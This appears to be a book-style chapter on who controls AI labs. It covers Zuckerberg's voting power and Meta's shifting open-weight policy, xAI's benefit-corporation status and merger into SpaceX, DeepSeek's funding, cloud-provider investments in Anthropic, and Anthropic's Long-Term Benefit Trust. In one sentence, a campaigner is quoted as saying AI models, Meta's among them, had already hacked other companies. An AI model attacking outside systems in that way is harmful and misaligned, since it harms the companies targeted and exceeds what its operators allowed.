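Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Elon Musk at xAI and Liang Wenfeng at DeepSeek had enough votes to make changes as large as OpenAI's restructuring almost alone. OpenAI's leaders spent ten months getting from their first restructuring plan to one that two attorneys general would accept. The three founders could also draw on money from outside AI: Meta's advertising, Musk's fortune and later his rocket company SpaceX, and Liang's hedge fund. They still chose different policies on releasing their models, and Zuckerberg changed his twice.

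### Zuckerberg's votes

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Zuckerberg controlled 99.8% of Class B in April 2026 and very few Class A shares. He had about 13.5% of all the shares but 60.8% of the votes:

Zuckerberg's votes: 341.8 million × 10 + 0.6 million × 1 ≈ 3,419 million

All votes: 342.4 million × 10 + 2,196.0 million × 1 ≈ 5,620 million

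At Alphabet, Page and Brin have a majority only if they vote together. Zuckerberg doesn't need a partner.

In May 2026 Meta's shareholders voted on a proposal to end the unequal voting rights. It won 26.5% of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. Without Zuckerberg's shares, it would have won more than three-quarters. The board had opposed the proposal, arguing that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. Meta's spending on virtual reality supports that argument, or at least shows that the company can keep funding a project despite years of complaints from investors. Its Reality Labs division accounted for 18% of costs in 2025, or about $21 billion. Meta still made an operating profit of $83 billion that year, so Zuckerberg could pay for AI research without seeking money from a new investor.

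### From Llama to Muse

In February 2023, Meta released its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the forum 4chan. That July, Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2 and use it commercially. The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, which kept the model from Meta's largest rivals.

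Zuckerberg explained why Meta released Llama openly in a letter of July 2024. Apple's rules for iPhone apps had constrained Meta for years, and he did not want to depend on another company's closed AI in the same way. Meta did not sell access to its models, so it lost less by giving them away than OpenAI would have. He also hoped outside developers would improve the tools around Llama and make it cheaper to run. Open release helped competitors too. DeepSeek largely followed Llama's design for its first general language model, and in January 2025 it published reasoning models built directly on Llama.

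Llama 4 disappointed developers when Meta released it in April 2025. Meta had also entered a specially tuned version in a popular public ranking, different from the one people could download, and it never released the largest model in the series. In June Zuckerberg spent $14.3 billion on 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The New York Times reported in July that senior members of the group had discussed building a closed model instead. Late that month Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In October Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, and a few weeks later Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist and best-known advocate of open release, said he was leaving.

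The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without its weights. Four months later Zuckerberg partly reversed the policy again. On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that can run on a laptop, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. In October it published the weights of a much larger model, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

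Neither was Meta's best model. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September Meta had declined to say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. Meta also kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Wang cited security and performance, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

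### Control, competition or weak results?

Zuckerberg had a majority of the votes throughout, so his control can't explain why the policy changed, only why he could change it without negotiating. A board that answered to other shareholders might have questioned giving Llama away in 2023 and objected to the price of the new team in 2025.

The timing fits weak results better than it fits safety, the reason Zuckerberg gave. Meta's leaders were discussing a closed model within about three months of Llama 4's release, and Meta had spent so much on its new team that it had more to lose if rivals copied its work. Zuckerberg did not invent the safety concern afterwards, since he had said in 2024, before Llama 4, that he might stop publishing weights if models became much more capable. But Meta had no frontier model to withhold in July 2025, which makes safety a less convincing reason for the timing.

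Competition probably explains much of Meta's return to open weights in 2026. Chinese companies were by then leading in open models, and businesses wanted cheaper alternatives to closed ones, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Zuckerberg used the launch to ask the US government to loosen restrictions on training data. He presented open models as a way to stop a few institutions from controlling superintelligence. PPC Land noted that his 6,542-word essay never mentioned advertising, which had brought Meta $59.36 billion in one quarter.

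OpenAI, which had released no open language models since GPT-2, had adopted a similar policy in August 2025, when it published the weights of two models but kept its best ones closed. This is some evidence that a company controlled by a foundation and one controlled by its founder were converging on the same policy, although Meta could see what OpenAI had done, so its decision may not have been independent.

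Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each release met them, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*. The directors could embarrass him by objecting or resigning, but he has enough votes to replace all of them at the next annual election. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, doubted that Meta could control superintelligence. He told Fortune (2026) that models including Meta's own had already hacked other companies.

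### xAI's legal form

Musk's new company, X.AI Corp., was incorporated in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to the *Filing History* (2023) on SilverFlume, the state's business portal. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Musk, asking labs for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

xAI took the form of a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC. Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder. On paper this was stricter than Delaware's reporting rule for PBCs.

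xAI gave up the status on 9 May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. The change attracted little attention until CNBC reported it in 2025, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounted. The campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had found the filings. Musk's own lawyer was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation in court in May 2025, and xAI had never published the expected impact reports, according to a summary of CNBC's report on Dailymotion. Dropping the status therefore probably changed little about how xAI operated. OpenAI's charity had two attorneys general watching its conversion, but nobody had a comparable role at xAI.

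### How quickly Musk could build

In 2024 xAI turned a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus. The company says it installed the first 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days and doubled the number in another 92. OpenAI's partners took longer in Abilene, Texas, where they broke ground in June 2024 and had the first buildings running in September 2025. But they had to put up new buildings, so Musk's authority can't explain the whole difference.

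Musk could also move resources between his companies. In June 2024 CNBC reported on internal Nvidia emails showing that he had diverted 12,000 chips from Tesla to X and xAI. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to install them. Tesla shareholders sued him that month, accusing him of starting xAI at Tesla's expense. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had feared a conflict of this kind.

The local grid could not at first supply enough power, so xAI brought in gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted as many as 35 and said xAI had no air permits for them. The county health department issued a permit for 15 in July 2025, about a year after the first turbines started running. Musk's control let xAI decide quickly to build, but the company also gained time by starting before regulators had settled what needed a permit.

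### The mergers and the listing

In March 2025 Musk merged xAI with X, the social network he also controlled, in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting its debts. xAI gained X's data and users, and X's investors gained shares in an AI company. In February 2026 SpaceX, which Musk also controlled, bought the combined business in a deal that reportedly valued it at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion.

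After the second merger, xAI had a parent, SpaceX, to pay its bills. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, while its satellite internet service, Starlink, brought in nearly 70% of the company's revenue, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026) reported that in the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX made capital investments of $7.7 billion in AI, $1.1 billion in space, and $1.3 billion in satellites and connectivity. The AI investment exceeded the company's total revenue for the quarter, which Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put at $4.69 billion. Unlike DeepMind's founders, who had to persuade Google to keep spending, Musk controlled the parent company himself.

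SpaceX listed on Nasdaq in June 2026. Before the offering, Musk owned 12.3% of its one-vote Class A shares and 93.6% of its ten-vote Class B shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). Class B shareholders elect a majority of the directors however the other shareholders vote, as Fortune (2026) explained. Musk would therefore still choose most of the board even if SpaceX sold enough new Class A stock to take him below half of all votes. Nasdaq treats such a business as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some Nasdaq rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent.

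SpaceX's public shareholders may also find it hard to sue on the company's behalf. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) identifies it as a Texas corporation, and Texas law lets a listed company bar such suits by shareholders who own less than a threshold it sets, up to 3% of its stock. At a company worth $1 trillion, meeting a 3% threshold would take $30 billion of stock, while a balancing-duty suit at a listed Delaware PBC requires at most $2 million.

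Outsiders and employees still had some influence, though none of them could veto a training run or a release beforehand. SpaceX had to publish audited accounts, which gave the public its first detailed look at the AI losses. Governments could restrict xAI's products. In January 2026, after users made its chatbot Grok produce sexualised pictures of real women and children, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. X then restricted the feature. Employees could leave, and by February half of xAI's twelve founders had left.

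### DeepSeek's hedge fund and its chips

Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou, China, that uses AI to trade, and used its money to set up DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022. Liang told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2023 that venture capitalists needed to sell their stakes eventually and wanted products soon, which did not suit a lab that put research first.

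Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, explained the lab's open releases to 36Kr in July 2024. He thought a closed model gave only a temporary advantage, because others would catch up, and that a company's lasting strength was what its team had learned. He said publishing also earned engineers respect, which helped attract talented people. OpenAI's founders had also used openness to recruit before their lab became closed, but Liang said DeepSeek would stay open.

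In the same interview he said DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American restrictions. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

This figure covers only the final training run. It excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of owning the chips, so the full cost of building DeepSeek was much higher. The scarcity of chips gave its engineers a strong reason to use each one efficiently, but it also limited the size of the models they could attempt. US export restrictions tightened in October 2023 to include the H800. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, can run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek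 takes outside money for the first time* (2026).

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026. It raised more than $7.4 billion at a valuation of over $50 billion, and Liang supplied about $3 billion of that, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint as *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. He owned nearly 90% of the company before the round and would still have owned roughly 80% afterwards. Most of the other investors, including the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, had to invest through a partnership that he manages. They got no votes and agreed to hold their stakes for five years.

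Unlike the other investors, China's national AI fund put about $150 million directly into DeepSeek and kept its voting rights. Under earlier plans, it might have led the round. Its stake would be about 0.3%, far too small to outvote Liang, though the Chinese government can regulate DeepSeek without owning any of it. These terms come from unnamed sources, and Reuters could not independently verify them, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*.

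Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly told investors before the round that he was committed to AGI. He also promised to continue open development. Some investors had urged him to find more ways to charge users, but they had little power to make him do so. Tencent may have more influence as a customer, because it has built DeepSeek's models into its own apps.

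Even with this money, DeepSeek had far less than its American rivals. Anthropic had raised $65 billion the month before, and OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March. An analyst quoted in Outlook Business's *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* argued that DeepSeek had no reason to match their computing budgets while it could not buy the best American chips. If that is right, a licence to export those chips to DeepSeek would have changed its scaling strategy more than a richer investor would.

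### Choosing a strategy through investors

Two former OpenAI executives sought similar freedom without a parent company or a fortune of their own. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. He raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. His investors knew the company would have no revenue for years. But by November 2025 he was less sure of the plan and said there was value in letting the public see powerful AI as it developed.

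Mira Murati, who started Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025, planned to sell products. She raised $2 billion that July at a $12 billion valuation, and reportedly obtained a board vote that outweighed all the other directors' votes combined. In October the company released Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt open-weight models.

Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines lost co-founders despite their investors' patience. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, and when Sutskever refused, it hired his co-founder Daniel Gross. It also hired Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines. Two more Thinking Machines co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

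| Lab | Controller | Main funder | Release policy | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg, with 60.8% of votes | Meta's advertising | Closed best models, open weights for some others | Open Llama to closed Muse Spark in April 2026; some open weights again from August |
| xAI | Musk, with 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before the listing | Private investors, then SpaceX | Mostly closed, with weights published for some older models | Dropped benefit corporation status in 2024 |
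| DeepSeek | Liang | High-Flyer, then Liang and outside investors | Open weights | Accepted outside money in 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever leads it; voting terms not public | Venture capital | No product by late 2025 | Sutskever became more open to gradual release |
| Thinking Machines | Murati, reportedly through a weighted board vote | Venture capital and chip companies | Paid tools for adapting open models | None clear by early 2026 |

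Five labs are too few to isolate the effect of a controlling founder, particularly when they also differ in country, wealth and access to chips. But Zuckerberg, Musk and Liang all had secure control and chose different release policies, so control alone does not determine whether a lab is open or closed.

A lab's position in the market explains more about whether it opens its models, though not everything. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot have different owners from DeepSeek and also publish weights, which suggests that conditions in China, as well as Liang's beliefs, contributed to DeepSeek's openness. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading models closed under three different forms of governance. But trailing labs do not always open theirs, since xAI and Meta both released closed models while they were behind.

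## Cloud and chip companies as investors and suppliers, 2023–2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have no parent company to pay for their computing, so they have raised much of their money from the companies that supply it. Microsoft made the first such deal, with OpenAI, in 2019. From 2023 Amazon and Google made similar deals with Anthropic, and the chip company Nvidia later invested in both labs. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, published totals for its compute commitments ranged from $417 billion to nearly $900 billion. The lower totals leave out deals that Anthropic could cancel or had only planned.

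### How an investment comes back as revenue

A cloud company that invests in a lab pays cash for shares, or for notes it can later convert into shares. In a linked contract, the lab agrees to spend at least a fixed sum on the company's cloud service over several years. The cloud company builds the data centres, and the lab pays to use them, partly with the money the company invested. A chip company's money returns to it through a cloud company. For example, Nvidia invests in a lab, the lab rents Nvidia chips from a cloud company, and the cloud company buys those chips from Nvidia.

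In its first deal with Anthropic, Amazon invested $4 billion in convertible notes between September 2023 and March 2024, according to *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission. The table shows the investment as one payment and spreads Anthropic's spending evenly. Amazon's real costs are not public, so the table uses an assumed cost of 60 cents for each dollar of service.

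| | First day | Each year | Total after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon invests | $4 billion | $0 | $4 billion |
| Amazon books as cloud revenue | $0 | $0.8 billion | $4 billion |
| Amazon spends on the service | $0 | $0.48 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Anthropic still owes | $4 billion | Falls by $0.8 billion | $0 |

After five years, Amazon has paid out a net $2.4 billion for a stake it bought for $4 billion. It has saved money only if the computing capacity would otherwise have gone unused. If Amazon could have sold that capacity to another customer at the same price, the stake cost the full $4 billion.

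Amazon records its stake in Anthropic as an asset and books revenue only as it supplies the computing. A rise in the stake's value can add to Amazon's profit. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, pointed out that Google and Amazon include their big Anthropic contracts only within larger totals in their filings, so outsiders can't easily see how much cloud revenue depends on Anthropic.

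Suppose demand falls after two years and Anthropic has no use for the rest of the capacity. It still owes Amazon $2.4 billion. If it has the cash, it pays for idle machines, and its shareholders, including Amazon, bear the loss. If it goes bankrupt, Amazon may recover little of the debt and its stake may be worth nothing, but it keeps the data centres. One cloud company in the FTC study wrote internally that its downside was limited because it could resell the capacity or use it itself. That is a reasonable view if one lab fails, but if demand for AI falls everywhere, other customers will want fewer chips too.

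Lenders have since taken on some of the risk. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) described deals in which a specially created company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies Google-designed AI chips, backs much of the debt, so it would bear part of the loss if Anthropic stopped paying rent. The first deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October 2026.

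### What the investors obtained

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. By the time FTC staff reported a year later, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic, according to public accounts. The staff withheld many details about which company held which rights to protect trade secrets.

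The investor right that most directly affected deployment covered new models. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a model on its own before launching it on the investor's cloud, or reserve a substantially better model for its direct customers. These terms did not let the investor block a release, but they made a cautious release harder. A lab that wanted to try a model first on its own service, where it could watch for misuse, would have had to put it on the investor's cloud as well.

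The investors also got business and technical information about their partners. At least one could see how many customers bought directly from the lab, and one followed weekly revenue trends. Multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the lab's core technology, and one investor planned to train its own models on its partner's output. The labs in turn got discounted computing, engineering help and access to the cloud companies' business customers.

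In a section on possible effects, the staff also warned that the contracts could make it hard for a lab to change suppliers. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which fellow FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, supported publishing the contract terms but told readers to skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. The report is therefore better evidence of the contracts' terms than of their effect on competition.

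Britain's CMA can review a deal that gives an investor "material influence" over a company's policy, the lowest level of control that counts as a merger, but only if the business is large enough in Britain. Amazon's notes could convert only into non-voting shares in Anthropic, and its supply of computing was not exclusive. But Amazon had a right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. UKTN (2024) reported that it also had a right of first notification if control of Anthropic changed hands. The CMA never decided whether this amounted to material influence, because Anthropic's British sales did not exceed £70 million and the two companies did not reach a 25% share of any market it examined.

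In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seat, and other investors held the same or similar consultation rights. Those rights were in a private side letter, first signed in October 2022, that the CMA learned about only in April 2024. The law firm Weil thought the non-exclusive supply and distribution agreements were central to the decision.

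The CMA reached a different finding on Microsoft, which had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had a "high degree" of material influence over OpenAI but did not control its commercial policy, according to MLex's *Microsoft-OpenAI relationship detailed in text of UK watchdog's merger analysis* (2025). Because Microsoft's influence had not increased to control, there was no new merger to review. ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reported that Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, warned that this was not a clean bill of health.

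### Anthropic's deals in its 2026 prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. The table combines press accounts of the investments with purchase terms from the prospectus, as collected in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Company | Money for Anthropic | What Anthropic agreed to buy | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion invested, up to $15 billion more | At least $110 billion, 2026–2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
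| Google | About $23 billion invested, $20 billion more | At least $114.5 billion, 2026–2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in possible financing | About $161.2 billion in rent for Google-designed chips | Only on default |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion pledged | At least $44.9 billion, 2026–2033 | Only for breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion pledged | Its chips, through other suppliers | Depends on the supplier |
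| AMD | Up to $5 billion pledged | More than $20 billion of chips, expected | Only for breach |
| SpaceX | None disclosed | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

The contracts grew quickly. When Microsoft and Nvidia announced their investments in November 2025, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). By October the two companies had agreed to add enough capacity that the monthly bill would rise to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivered all of it.

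Nvidia gains mainly when labs use more of its chips, because it does not run one of the large clouds that resell Claude. In September 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. In February 2026 it committed $30 billion.

### Reconciling the totals

The lowest total, $417 billion, covers agreements Anthropic had signed since the end of 2025, according to Hindustan Times. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* dates the same figure to 31 December 2025. That date must be wrong, because Anthropic then had only about $55 billion of minimum purchases and about $50 billion of leases that had not begun. UA.News reached $542–567 billion by adding $125–150 billion for Google-designed chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

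Reuters had earlier seen a draft of the prospectus with commitments of $518 billion, about 80% of them payable regardless of use or impossible to cancel, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The six contracts in that account add up to the total:

$111.1bn (Google) + $110bn (Amazon) + $31.4bn (Microsoft) + $161.2bn (Broadcom) + $84.5bn (SpaceX) + $20bn (AMD) ≈ $518bn

The contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom make up the 80%. Between the draft and the public version, Anthropic enlarged its deals with SpaceX and Microsoft. The public version also included large contracts with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Tom's Hardware added everything up and got $782–807 billion. Its figures sort into four groups:

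| Kind of commitment | Suppliers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum payments or leases that Anthropic cannot cancel at will | Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft | $431 billion |
| Payments that depend mainly on delivery | Nscale, Lambda, AMD | About $106 billion |
| Payments that Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice | SpaceX | Up to $121 billion |
| Planned purchases with conditions | Google and other suppliers of its chips | $125–150 billion |

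Only a little over half of the total is firmly binding. Under the SpaceX contract, for example, if Anthropic gave notice at the end of March 2027, it would owe at most about $22 billion from December 2026 until it left, instead of $120.5 billion. Press coverage of the listing in November put total commitments at nearly $900 billion without a breakdown. That figure may include newer leases for data centres that Anthropic plans to rent directly, some of which could overlap with the Broadcom deals.

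Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything. The SpaceX contract, which is not binding, accounts for about $37 billion of that, leaving roughly $66 billion for the four binding ones. Anthropic's revenue was running at $46 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026 and at $81 billion by the end of October. At the October rate, it could pay for the binding contracts but would have little left for salaries, other suppliers and reseller fees.

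OpenAI's position looks harder, though outsiders know less about its contracts because it has not published a prospectus. The Wall Street Journal's figure of around $750 billion by the end of the decade is nearly $190 billion a year if spread evenly over four years, while OpenAI's annualised revenue in November was about $50 billion. A large part of the $750 billion is the $250 billion of Azure services OpenAI agreed to buy in 2025. Press reports that year also described a contract with Oracle worth about $300 billion. CNA compared Anthropic's draft total with Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project, but OpenAI expects to share that cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX.

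### Do fixed payments lead to earlier releases?

A lab with fixed computing bills has a strong reason to sell more, because an idle chip costs it about as much as a busy one. Anthropic earned $0.40 of revenue per dollar of compute in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, as demand rose faster than the capacity it had ordered 12 to 18 months earlier. If demand falls short, a lab must still pay for the capacity it ordered. Hindustan Times reported that Dario Amodei said on a podcast in early 2026 that if he overestimated growth by a year, "then you go bankrupt".

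There is less evidence that the payments have already made Anthropic release models sooner. It told investors that customers had consistently wanted more computing than it had, so it did not need a new model to fill idle machines. In the first half of 2026, it spent at most 27% of its compute spending on serving customers and most of the rest on training, research and internal use. If it ran short of money, it could move chips from research to paying customers without releasing a new model, although its later models would be worse.

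That pressure should grow from 2027, when payments begin on more of the contracts. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 47%, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million as its computing costs climbed. Some of its funding also depends on results. Google's further $20 billion is tied to performance targets, and Amazon's April 2026 deal offered $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion more on milestones, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If the targets measure sales, they add to the pressure from its computing bills.

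Anthropic's founders had believed in scaling since their time at OpenAI. Investment from cloud companies probably affected how fast they could act on that belief and how hard it would be to slow down later.

### Several suppliers, and investors without votes

The CMA's decisions suggest that having several suppliers protects a lab. Microsoft had more influence over OpenAI, which had depended on it for computing, than Google had over Anthropic, which also bought from Amazon. Anthropic has since written software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. This makes it easier for Anthropic, a very large customer, to threaten to leave a supplier that treats it badly.

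Having several contracts protects Anthropic less than it might seem. Google-designed chips account for just over half of the $782–807 billion, because Google, Broadcom and other companies all supply them. The SpaceX contract is the easiest for Anthropic to leave, but SpaceX can also end it easily, and SpaceX's Grok competes with Claude. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion. Anthropic could afford that, but it might not find the same number of chips elsewhere within 90 days.

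Amazon and Google hold Class N shares in Anthropic, as the blogger Zvi noted in his reading of the prospectus. These shares carry no votes, whereas OpenAI's Class N shares let its Foundation choose directors. In 2024, an Anthropic spokesperson welcomed the CMA's finding on Google and called Anthropic "an independent company", according to the East Anglian Daily Times. There is no public evidence that either investor has stopped or ordered a release.

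But the CMA examined a much smaller relationship. Anthropic's publicly reported commitment to Google was at least $3 billion then and is at least 38 times that now. The CMA also accepted that a supplier of computing could gain material influence over a company that depends on it, even without any votes. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have leverage because they sell Anthropic's models. Their marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first six months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic warned investors that these companies can see its prices, could favour their own models, and have incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its interests. If Amazon promoted its own models over Claude, Anthropic could lose sales even though Amazon had not used any of its rights as a shareholder.

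### The charge of circular financing

Critics call these arrangements "circular" because the same companies put cash into a lab and take it back as revenue. They worry that this makes demand for AI look stronger than it is. At least one cloud company has responded that separate teams decide on investments and cloud contracts, but the FTC found internal documents suggesting that several companies saw the two as linked. The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic* reported Amazon's main defence, that its money helps "spur entry and competition". Satya Nadella was open about the circularity when Microsoft invested in Anthropic, saying the companies would increasingly be each other's customers, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*.

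The criticism fits the 2023 deal better than the 2026 ones. Amazon's first $4 billion could have covered everything Anthropic had committed to spend with Amazon. By October 2026, the money Amazon had invested or promised came to 30% of the minimum Anthropic owed it. The figure was 38% for Google and 11% for Microsoft. Customers or other investors will have to pay the rest. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion, well above its $8.95 billion bill for compute and infrastructure. At the end of June, it still held $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding.

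The greater danger in the newer deals is that Anthropic has committed to buy more computing capacity than its future customers will pay for. Its suppliers would lose money too, because they have built data centres relying on those commitments. If demand for AI fell, Amazon could lose cloud revenue and have to write down its stake in Anthropic in the same quarter.

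## Anthropic's trust, founder share and stock-market listing, 2023–2026

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, but two shares that were not for sale largely determine who runs the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds one, which gives it the right to choose directors. Anthropic's seven founders hold the other, which carries more votes than all the ordinary shares combined. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 to hold the company to its mission. In 2026 it added the founders' share and a rule that makes it harder for the trust to replace a majority of the board.

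### The design of 2023

Anthropic's founders had planned some outside oversight since 2021, when they wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for their first funding round. Anthropic spent the next two years reworking the idea with lawyers and created the trust's special Class T shares when it closed its Series C funding round in May 2023.

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but only stockholders could elect, remove or sue its directors. The company argued from economics that customers and suppliers can bargain over what a company does to them, while the general public usually can't. It thought AI might do unusually large harm to people outside any contract, so it wanted a stockholder with no money at stake to represent them.

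The Class T shares let the trust elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three. Each step depended on time or on how much money Anthropic had raised, but the company promised the trust a majority within four years regardless. Investors from the Series C round onwards got one seat. The trustees also received advance notice of certain major corporate actions and a broad right to ask for information, though the company could withhold some of it, such as confidential customer data.

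The trustees got no veto over training runs or releases. Anthropic did not expect them to interfere with its ordinary commercial strategy. It hoped they would make sure its leaders tested models for catastrophic risks and protected the models from theft by governments, even if this let a competitor reach the market first.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. According to Morley and colleagues, before an election the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Outsiders therefore have no vote on who becomes a trustee, and no clear way to complain about one. The trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough, but not by people harmed by an Anthropic model.

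Anthropic called the trust an experiment and made it possible to change. The trustees can agree an amendment with the stockholders, and they could also agree one with the directors until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can amend the arrangement without the trustees, and the required majority rises as the trust's power grows. Outsiders found this last route hard to assess because they did not know how much stock each investor held, and so which investors could reach the threshold together.

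OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman two months after Anthropic published these details, and Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. The company's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (2024). An Anthropic spokesperson gave a narrower answer in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, saying that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President". The trust did lack that power, but it was going to choose most of the directors, who can remove a chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said "Yes, I think we could" when asked whether she could see a similar crisis there.

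### How the trust used its seats

In December 2023 the trust had the right to elect one director. It filled that seat in May 2024 with Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent. A year later it chose Reed Hastings, the chairman of Netflix (Los Angeles Times, *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic*, 2025). Two years after its creation, the trust had therefore chosen two of the five directors. The others were Dario and Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

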